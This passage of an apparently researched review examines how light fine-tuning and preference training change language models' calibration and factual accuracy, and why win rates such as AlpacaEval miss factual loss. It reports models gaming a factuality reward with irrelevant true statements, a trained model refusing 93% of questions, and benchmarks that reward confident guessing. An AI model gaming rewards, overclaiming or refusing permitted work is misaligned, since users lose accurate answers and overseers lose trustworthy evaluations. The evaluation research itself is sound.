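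The results are clearer for average token probability alone, whose ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in mathematics. Some of the improvement probably came from the models learning the task, since they often didn't properly attempt it before training.

A better ranking can still come with overconfidence. Between the first epoch and the final version of Llama 3.1 8B, average token probability rose while quality fell for 51% of the answers to the passage questions. For 12%, probability fell while quality rose. Most of the other models showed the same tendency less strongly. Flan-T5 was an exception, as it mainly became less confident in translations that had improved.

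The same researchers also fine-tuned the models on part of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. When the confidence score was average token probability, the results for the fine-tuned models ranged from 47% to 64%. Qwen's result fell from 69% to 55%. The test set was small, so the individual changes are uncertain, but token probability was clearly a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

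Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.2 points and an accuracy of 43.4% for Vicuna 7B. They class Vicuna as a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the only training they describe is fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. That would make it an imitation model with no preference training. They didn't run the same test on the Llama 2 base model, so the ECE doesn't show how much imitation changed the model's calibration.

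These experiments are thin and indirect evidence about small or imitated training sets. None of them measures ECE before and after SFT on about a thousand general chat examples, as LIMA used, and none changes only whether a person or a stronger model wrote the answers. They also measure token probabilities or agreement between answers rather than tone, and the argument about copied firmness applies most directly to tone.

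### Preference training is a separate case

The best-known example of lost calibration comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training than SFT. Xiao and colleagues credit OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report with first observing that a well-calibrated pretrained model became poorly calibrated after RLHF. This doesn't show how light SFT affects calibration, because RLHF uses a different training signal.

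In preference training, overconfidence could come from the way the data record people's choices. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A calibrated model would give A a 70% probability, but each training pair records only a winner. The DPO loss for a pair keeps falling as the model favours the winner more strongly, so the model's preference can rise far above 70%. Xiao and colleagues propose that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is correct.

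They tested three models trained with DPO, along with Vicuna, on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other multiple-choice sets. They then gave each model further SFT on 3,000 questions from the same sources, for five epochs, and had GPT-4 compare its AlpacaEval answers with those of the earlier version:

| Model | ECE before (points) | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wins against the earlier version |
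|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 19.5 | 2.4 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 51.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 5.4 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 6.5 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 47.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 3.8 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 46.5% |

Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated preference-trained models, so the starting errors are not typical of such models in general. The researchers left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests.

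The improvement is more informative because it comes from SFT on a small dataset. Fine-tuning on few examples can evidently reduce calibration error as well as increase it. ECE also fell from 9–13 points to 2–7 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data. But the training answers were single letters, so the result may not extend to the tone or accuracy of longer answers.

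In three of the four comparisons, the judge preferred the old and new versions about equally often, although the calibration error had fallen by at least two thirds. A developer who looked only at the win rate would hardly have noticed the improvement in calibration.

Zhu and colleagues found less harm from preference training. When they applied reinforcement learning to their Alpaca-tuned model, using answers ranked by GPT-4, its ECE didn't clearly rise further. But the model was already overconfident, and they used LoRA for this stage, which may have limited the change.

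*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.1 points higher. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. Released chat models often have preference training as well as supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the error came from either stage.

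### Training a model to express doubt

Ordinary demonstrations rarely match a model's own uncertainty, so some developers build training data that matches it. In the usual procedure, described by Wu and colleagues, a developer asks the model questions, grades its answers, and then fine-tunes it to show more confidence where it was right and less where it was wrong. R-Tuning, a 2024 method by Zhang, Diao and colleagues, trains a model to signal low confidence by refusing to answer. Later methods train models to state a percentage or use hedging phrases instead.

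This works only as well as the signal used to decide which claims to mark as doubtful. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the models' lists of doubtful claims barely separated false claims from true ones, even though the models had partly learned to predict their own uncertainty scores. They achieved 57% to 72% at separating claims with high uncertainty scores from the rest, with 50% expected by chance.

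When the signal used to decide on refusals only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, the model withholds many correct answers to avoid errors. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and it learns to refuse 55% of those it would get wrong and 45% of those it would get right. It then avoids 22 errors but withholds 27 correct answers. Of the 51 answers it still gives, 33 are right, so accuracy on answered questions rises only from 60% to 65%. If the two rates were 65% and 35%, it would avoid 26 errors and withhold 21 correct answers, and accuracy on answered questions would be 74%.

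Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" labels removed about five wrong answers for every right one lost, but their test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions. Open-ended prompts are harder to sort, and Becker and colleagues' model refused some that need no facts. When the signal is wrong, a warning next to a doubtful claim does less harm than a refusal, because the reader still gets the answer and can check it.

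## Models scored on both preference and accuracy

Showing that a win rate can rise while accuracy falls requires both scores for the same models. Several studies report both, but only some test SFT alone. The others add preference training, so light fine-tuning may explain little of any accuracy loss they find.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023, developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting results close to ChatGPT's own. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To check such claims, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitation models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens. Much of the data came from about 50,000 conversations on ShareGPT, a website where users post their chats with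 ChatGPT.

About 70 crowd workers compared pairs of answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added training data, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trend.

Training on the conversations lowered LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17% to 10%, and the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%.

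Some of this fall may come from the format of the answers. Exact match counts a correct answer as wrong if the model wraps it in a full sentence, which a model trained on conversations is more likely to do. Solved examples in the prompt would reduce the problem, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompts had any. The researchers suspect a mismatch between conversational training and this kind of test. They also didn't record which questions each base model could answer beforehand, so we can't tell how many facts the models forgot.

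One pair of answers shows how difficult the crowd workers' task was. The prompt asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and explains that actor-critic methods add a "critic", a network that estimates how good a situation is, which makes learning more stable. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it wrongly claims that standard REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses a separate one for each action. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, which is slightly harsh because its first sentence correctly describes the two components of an actor-critic method. A reader who didn't know the subject could easily accept the rest.

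The researchers also measured how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98% between the same two models.

Training on a stronger model's answers doesn't always make a model less accurate. For a different training set, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real examples. Training on these raised the smaller LLaMA's accuracy from 17% to 22% and the larger one's from 20% to 27%, which closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT.

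Nobody sorted these 6,000 examples by whether LLaMA already knew the answers, but the ten seed questions cover facts such as the bird in *The Lion King* and the first Harry Potter film. LLaMA may have half known many such facts, and training on half-known facts also improved recall in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. The models also learned to give short answers, which score well under exact match, and some of the generated questions may have resembled test questions.

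Since 2023, developers have also begun training models on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B this way, by fine-tuning a Qwen model on outputs from its much larger R1. This doesn't seem to give a small model much factual knowledge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) gave the distilled model 500 difficult questions from the SimpleQA test. It attempted about 449 and got 9 right. They didn't test the original Qwen model, so the result doesn't show whether training on R1's outputs made the model less accurate.

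Stronger models now edit or label training data as well as write answers. GPT-5 mini removed unfamiliar claims in Becker and colleagues' experiments, for example. The 2023 results apply to copying whole answers into base models much weaker than today's.

### Fifteen thousand Alpaca examples

Kaplan and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary light fine-tuning. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Facts in this dataset are scattered through longer answers, so they used Llama 3.3 70B to flag the examples that contained them. They then wrote short questions about those facts, sorted the questions with SliCK and set some aside to test what the model retained.

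They compared ordinary SFT with two of their remedies for forgetting: self-distillation, which penalises drift from an earlier version of the model, and training only the attention layers.

| Training | AlpacaEval rate at epoch 4 | Accuracy on known facts at the end | Fall from peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
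| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

Ordinary SFT raised the AlpacaEval rate by 11.7 points and lowered factual accuracy by 2.5 points. Comparing the final model with the base model probably understates how much it forgot, because accuracy rose before it fell. The initial rise was presumably due to the models learning how to answer such questions. Accuracy peaked at 86.9% across the runs before ordinary SFT brought it down to 79.5%.

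Kaplan and colleagues measured the AlpacaEval preference rate at epoch 4, where the rate on validation prompts was best, but measured accuracy at the end of training. So the results don't show that any single version of the model had both a 50.5% preference rate and 79.5% accuracy. If the model was still forgetting facts after epoch 4, stopping there would have preserved more of them.

This affects the comparison between methods less, because all the accuracy figures come from the end of training. Self-distillation kept 5.7 points more accuracy than ordinary SFT, and its AlpacaEval rate was at least as high. At least in this experiment, raising the model's preference score did not require making it less factual.

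### FLAME and an attempt to reproduce it

Lin and colleagues measured both scores on a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They trained their baseline with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers from OpenAssistant, then with DPO. For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model generated several answers to each prompt and scored them itself for how well they followed the instructions.

FLAME uses the base model's own answers to factual prompts in SFT. It also adds pairs of answers to factual prompts in the DPO stage. In each pair, the better answer is the one with the larger share of claims that retrieved documents support.

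Ordinary SFT lowered factual precision before any DPO. The base model scored 53.1% on biographies when it had five solved examples in its prompt, while the SFT model scored 44.7%. The SFT model made about 6 more correct claims and 13 more wrong ones per biography. Part of the difference may come from the solved examples, which can encourage shorter and safer biographies. Lin and colleagues give no win rate for the base model, so this comparison can't show whether preference also rose.

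Amatya and colleagues retrained all four versions at the same size. They had to replace some components, including the reward models, which Lin and colleagues hadn't released, and the AlpacaEval judge, which OpenAI had retired. Both teams measured win rates against the baseline with SFT and DPO, which therefore scores 50% by definition:

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, reproduction | Biography FActScore, original | Biography FActScore, reproduction |
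|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.1% | 26.1% | 44.7% | 53.9% |
| SFT + DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.3% | 51.6% |
| FLAME, SFT only | 29.1% | 19.3% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

In both studies, the judge strongly preferred the model with ordinary DPO to the one with SFT alone, although the DPO model's biographies were slightly less accurate. In the original study, DPO made AlpacaEval answers about 64% longer. It added an average of 3.5 correct claims to each biography, but also 8.2 wrong ones.

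However, the loss of accuracy depends on the test. On the factual prompts in AlpacaEval, DPO raised FActScore from 38.6% to 41.6% in the original study and lowered it from 44.3% to 43.7% in the reproduction.

Lin and colleagues also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant built on the same base model. It had the highest win rate (66.2%) and the lowest biography score (33.2%) of the models they compared, with almost two wrong claims for every correct one. Meta used private data and several stages of training, so it is unclear which stage caused the errors.

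FLAME did less well in the reproduction. It still had a higher biography score than the ordinary pipeline, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Its win rate was 37.7%, compared with the reported 51.2%, and adjusting for answer length raised it only to 38.6%. Amatya and colleagues conclude that they reproduced the improvement in factuality, but not the finding that FLAME is as helpful as the ordinary pipeline. They trained each model once, with different reward models and a newer judge, so they can't say which change caused the lower win rate.

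The SFT stage matters more for light fine-tuning. In the original study, replacing human answers with the base model's own raised FActScore by 4.8 points and the win rate by 2. In the reproduction, FActScore rose by only 0.7 points and the win rate fell by 6.8. Becker and colleagues also found no improvement from training on a model's unchecked answers, so this part of FLAME now has rather weak support.

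Preference training can also do more harm than SFT when the preferred answers contain unfamiliar facts. In their pilot study, Lin and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents over its own. Its FActScore was 23.5%, compared with 35.7% after SFT alone. When they instead took both biographies in each pair from the model and labeled the one with the higher FActScore as preferred, the trained model scored 41.6%.

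### More factuality methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues also applied FLAME and four newer factuality methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and ran the same tests on each result. None of the methods clearly made the model more factual. With FLAME, 33.8% of the model's claims in biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% for the original model. On factual AlpacaEval prompts, the share was 62.1% with FLAME and 61.8% for the original. Neither difference is statistically significant.

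The two significant gains over the untrained model are unconvincing. FAITH, a method for short questions, produced one of them, but its biographies were only about three words long. FactGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward for supported claims, produced the other. It gained 1.7 points on a score that combines precision with the number of relevant facts, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers slightly changed the number of facts needed for full marks.

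These tests also have limits. The researchers trained small adapters instead of the whole model, ran each method once and gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its published number of training steps. They started with a finished assistant, so the results are poor evidence about turning a base model into an assistant.

After the SFT stages alone, the model made more unsupported guesses. Its closed-book accuracy rose, but it gave several times as many false answers. Before SFT, it answered 34 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, got 154 wrong and declined 812. After SFT on FactGRPO's 3,000 synthetic examples, it got 54 right and 530 wrong. After FAITH's SFT on short reference answers, it got 46 right and about 953 wrong, and almost never declined.

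KnowRL, another of the methods, shows the opposite problem. In the researchers' test, using it to train R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning raised the reported SimpleQA score from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this score covers only attempted questions, and the trained model refused to answer 93% of the 500 questions. The number of correct answers fell from 9 to 2.

A model can also score well on factuality by making true but irrelevant statements. In an early FactGRPO run, the researchers asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward. Roughly two-fifths of the biographies from methods that gave long answers contained such statements.

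The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. In this setting, a difference of two or three points between methods isn't strong evidence that one is more factual.

### Hallucination after preference training

DPO can teach errors directly if the preferred answer in a pair is false. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers a confident answer that Australia's capital is Sydney to a plain "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, F-DPO swaps them.

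It also changes the loss. For a preferred answer *A* and a rejected answer *B*, DPO calculates

*m* = log[*p*(*A*) ÷ *p*(*B*)] − log[*p*₀(*A*) ÷ *p*₀(*B*)]

where *p* is the current model's probability for an answer and *p*₀ is the starting model's. A positive *m* means that training has shifted the model towards *A*. The F-DPO loss is

loss = −log *σ*(*β*(*m* − *λ*))

where *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how quickly the loss changes. The penalty *λ* is 100 in the main experiments when *A* is factual and *B* is hallucinated. For all other pairs it is zero, which gives ordinary DPO.

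Suppose *β* is 0.1 and *m* has reached 5. The ordinary loss is about 0.47, and the penalty raises it to about 9.5. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards the factual answer long after ordinary DPO would have begun to push less strongly.

Chaduvula and colleagues applied both methods to seven models that were already chat assistants. GPT-4o-mini then graded each answer from 0 to 10, once for helpfulness and once for factuality. The hallucination rate is the share of answers with a factuality grade below 5. On AlpacaEval, the rates were:

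| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in six of the seven models, but most of the changes are tiny. For Qwen 2, the rise is about three answers out of 805. Only Llama 3.2 1B shows a fairly clear increase, of about 32 answers, and its helpfulness grade also fell, from 7.30 to 7.11. These AlpacaEval results therefore provide little evidence that helpfulness and factuality moved in opposite directions.

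On the researchers' own test set, ordinary DPO improved helpfulness in all seven models but raised the hallucination rate in five. For Llama 3 8B, the helpfulness grade rose from 5.57 to 6.36 while the hallucination rate rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. For Qwen 3 8B, helpfulness also improved, but the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 30.2%. F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than ordinary DPO in every model and also improved helpfulness.

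These results warrant some caution because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers, so F-DPO may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The factuality grades also seem to mix truth with safety. When one model agreed to help break into an agency's encrypted communications, GPT-4o-mini gave its answer a factuality grade of 1 because the answer encouraged illegal acts, and gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. Some of the "hallucinations" in this test set may therefore be harmful answers with few false claims.

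The paper also reports that SFT without DPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B from 50.0% to 37.1% on TruthfulQA, where a model has to choose the true answer from several options. SFT on only the demonstrations labelled as factual lowered it to 39.3%, while ordinary DPO without SFT lowered it to 47.2%. When the models wrote their own answers, SFT made the wording more similar to the reference answers, so a score for similar wording would have suggested that SFT helped.

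### Size of the differences

The table gives changes in percentage points, except in the last row:

| Comparison | Training that changed | Preference score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, 13B LLaMA before and after conversations | SFT | No score before training | −5 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, before and after Alpaca | SFT | +11.7 | −2.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, FLAME's SFT instead of ordinary SFT | SFT | +2.0 | +4.8 |
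| Amatya and colleagues, same comparison | SFT | −6.8 | +0.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, DPO after ordinary SFT | Preference training | +22.9 | −2.4 |
| Amatya and colleagues, same comparison | Preference training | +23.9 | −2.3 |
| Lin and colleagues, FLAME instead of SFT + DPO | Both | +1.2 | +5.6 |
| Amatya and colleagues, same comparison | Both | −12.3 | +2.6 |
| Chaduvula and colleagues, ordinary DPO on seven chat models, own test set | Preference training | Helpfulness up in all seven | Hallucination rate up in five, down in two |

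Chance alone typically moves a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts by about 1.8 points (the standard error). Differences of more than ten points between win rates are therefore very unlikely to be chance, but differences of one or two points, such as self-distillation's 1.8-point lead over ordinary SFT on AlpacaEval, mean little.

The factual changes are smaller and harder to judge. The Alpaca experiment's 2.5-point fall could be chance if the test had only a few hundred questions. The 7.4-point fall from the peak is more convincing, although measuring from the highest of many scores exaggerates it somewhat. The same kind of forgetting appeared in Kaplan and colleagues' controlled experiments, and the same remedies reduced it.

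The falls in FActScore after DPO were each measured on 183 biographies. Assuming the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across biographies, the standard error is 20 ÷ √183, or about 1.5 points. Neither fall would be convincing alone. Two separately trained pairs of models gave almost the same result, which makes a real effect more likely, but both teams used biography tests of the same size and kind.

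Only the first two rows compare a base model with the same model after ordinary SFT. The conversational LLaMA models clearly scored lower on Natural Questions, but their longer answers may explain part of the drop. The Alpaca experiment is therefore the most direct evidence that light fine-tuning can raise a preference score while a model forgets facts, but it tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence from 70-billion-parameter models mainly concerns DPO, where preference rose a lot and factual precision fell modestly.

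## What a win rate counts

In the Alpaca experiment, the model's preference rate rose by more than ten points while it lost factual knowledge. The judge may have overlooked the errors. But even a judge that noticed errors fairly often could produce this result, because of the test prompts and the way a win rate combines the verdicts.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer. If that probability is 70% for one answer, the model earns 0.7 of a win. A false statement in the model's answer therefore lowers the win rate only if it makes the judge less likely to prefer that answer.

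### Prompts that need no facts

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are meant to represent what people typed into Alpaca's public demo, and most of those people were not asking for facts. Lin and colleagues identified 241 factual prompts (30%) by asking their fine-tuned model whether each prompt required "factual knowledge from Wikipedia". Amatya and colleagues used the same classifier and selected 253 (31%). The close match is weak evidence that the selection is right, because both teams used the same method.

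The classifier seems rough. In examples that Lin and colleagues took from OpenAssistant, it counted a request to solve a cubic equation as factual, but not a question about whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems. A good answer to that question would probably make several factual claims. The share of prompts where a model could say something false is therefore likely above 30%, though a false claim would matter less in many of the prompts the classifier didn't count.

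This mix dilutes any factual loss. If forgetting lowers a model's win rate on the 241 factual prompts by 5 points, its overall win rate falls by 1.5 points. If better formatting also raises its win rate on the other prompts by 3 points, the overall win rate ends up 0.6 points higher.

### Errors that cancel out

A win rate compares two answers, so errors that both models make tend to cancel out. If the tested model and the baseline both place Benedict in Texas, the judge has to choose on other grounds. This is a particular problem when the baseline is an earlier version of the same model, since two versions trained on similar data probably share many errors.

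A much stronger baseline shares fewer errors with the tested model, but the tested model can lose nearly every comparison, so new errors can hardly lower its win rate. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, for example, had a win rate of only 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo.

The calculation also leaves out what the base model knew, so a forgotten fact and an unsupported guess have the same effect, if any, on the win rate.

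### Format, completeness and truth

The judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, so the win rate doesn't show whether a model won by being clearer, more complete or more accurate. Lin and colleagues describe a prompt asking for famous actors who started on Broadway. Their SFT model only listed names, while the DPO-trained models also described each actor. Many people would prefer the fuller answer, but that preference doesn't measure how many of the added details are true. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, who is less well known, the model with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a shorter one.

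A judge's instructions can add to the problem. In the DPO stage of that study, the model scored its own answers out of five. It awarded points for relevance, covering much of the question, usefulness, clear organisation, and being expert and engaging. No point was specifically for accuracy, although a judge might consider it when deciding whether an answer was useful or expert. Lin and colleagues argue that a single score of this kind tends to underrepresent factuality.

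Light fine-tuning is likely to improve the format and completeness of nearly every answer but add new errors to only some. Even a judge that penalises errors may therefore prefer the fine-tuned model on most prompts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of beating the baseline on each prompt. More fine-tuning then adds a factual error to its answers on 10% of prompts, or about 80 of the 805. The judge notices 30% of these errors. When it notices one, the model's chance of winning drops to 20%, and when it doesn't, the chance stays at 60%. The judge therefore notices a new error on 3% of all prompts, and the expected win rate becomes

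0.97 × 60% + 0.03 × 20% = 58.8%

The model now wins about 473 comparisons instead of 483, a fall of 1.2 points. The standard error of a 60% win rate on 805 prompts is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 805), or about 1.7 points, so a developer could easily dismiss the fall as chance. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because AlpacaEval averages probabilities instead of counting whole wins, but the fall would still be hard to detect. Using the formula above, the test would need about 6,700 prompts for the fall to be twice the standard error.

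A more attentive judge helps, but perhaps less than one might expect:

| New errors the judge notices | Prompts affected | Win rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 24 | 58.8% | 1.2 points |
| 60% | about 48 | 57.6% | 2.4 points |
| 100% | about 80 | 56.0% | 4.0 points |

A fall of 4 points would be noticeable if nothing else changed, but fine-tuning usually changes the style of the answers too. If the judge notices 30% of the errors, the chance of winning on the remaining prompts only has to rise from 60% to 61.2% to offset the loss. If the judge notices all of them, the chance has to rise to 64.4%.

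The damage could still be serious for someone who uses the model to look up facts. If all 80 or so errors are in answers to the 241 factual prompts, about a third of those answers contain a new error. Checking the claims in those answers would quickly reveal the problem, but the win rate would barely change.

### Controls for length and style

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a win rate by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues measured GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers. It rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when they asked the model for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise while still giving all the necessary information.

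They therefore developed a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term represents the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the prompt term allows for some prompts being harder than others. The length term is

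*φ* × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

where *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for that model. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

Suppose *φ* is 0.8, the other terms add up to zero, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then about 0.61, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

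After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's results with the three prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Some open models that wrote long answers lost several points.

The estimate is less reliable when a model's answers are all about equally long. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a fine-tuned model always writes much more than the baseline, the regression can't easily separate the effects of length and quality.

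On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site offers a similar correction, called style control, which adds terms for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Dubois and colleagues note that their own regression could also take terms for other biases.

Neither correction accounts for whether an answer is true. Length control removes the advantage a long answer gets from its length, but it doesn't penalize false claims. It may still help indirectly, because developers have less reason to train models to add details that may be false.

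Adding a term for false claims and setting it to zero wouldn't solve the problem either. The adjusted score would estimate which answer the judge would prefer if both contained the same number of false claims, which would remove any influence the errors had. This kind of control is suitable for features that shouldn't affect the score, but accuracy should affect it more than it does.

### Agreement with people

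AlpacaEval agrees closely with human preferences. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's and found that controlling for response length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, also describes AlpacaEval as validated against 20,000 human annotations.

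This agreement is good evidence that the judge's verdicts resemble people's, but it doesn't show that either depends on whether the answers are true. If the judge and a human voter both overlook the same false date, they can still prefer the same answer. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena users may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factuality. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not control for length and style because they found similar biases in the human preferences they analysed.

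A correlation across very different models also doesn't reliably predict the effect of small changes to one model. Stronger models usually write better and know more, so a ranking based only on writing could look much like a ranking based on knowledge. But light fine-tuning can improve a model's writing while reducing its factual accuracy.

However, agreement with people is the right standard for a measure of preference. AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing a model that follows instructions, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether such a model writes a usable email or a good story. Users reasonably care about clarity, tone and completeness as well as accuracy, and a factuality metric such as FActScore is of little use for judging a bedtime story.

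Factual scores also miss problems that a preference test would catch. FAITH's three-word biographies had the highest precision in Amatya and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1, but hardly anyone would choose them over an ordinary biography, so their win rate would have been low. A developer can reasonably use a rising win rate as evidence that people will like the model's answers, but not as evidence that its accuracy hasn't fallen.

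### Guessing in exams and comparisons

The scoring method also affects whether a model benefits from admitting that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". It shows that refusing is never the best choice under this rule. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats refusing whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

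They then reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a refusal scores zero. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula). Kang and colleagues' reward scheme follows the same principle, with a threshold of 60%.

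A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. The proof shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but not how much this makes real models hallucinate. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the narrower claim that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. In light fine-tuning, the incentive would affect the model mainly through the developer's choices. A developer who trains a model on each of several datasets and keeps the one with the highest score may end up with the one that guesses most.

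The proof doesn't directly apply to win rates, and none of the ten benchmarks uses pairwise preference. In an exam graded right or wrong, a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. In a pairwise comparison, a refusal can beat a wrong answer if the judge notices the error, but the wrong answer can win if the judge misses it, so a wrong guess may score higher than it would in an exam.

With the invented numbers from the worked example, this could favour guessing. Suppose a model has only a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If it guesses, it will be wrong 90% of the time, and the judge will notice 30% of those errors, or 27% of all guesses. Its chance of winning is therefore 0.73 × 60% + 0.27 × 20%, or about 49%. A refusal would have to win almost half of its comparisons to do as well. Even if the judge noticed every error, the guess would win 24% of the time.

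Several pieces of indirect evidence suggest that refusals usually do worse than this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, but it cites other work for this claim rather than measuring the preference.

In WildBench, the exception among the ten benchmarks, a language model grades answers to real users' prompts on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a poor answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that here too, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with false claims, though graders may apply the instructions differently in practice.

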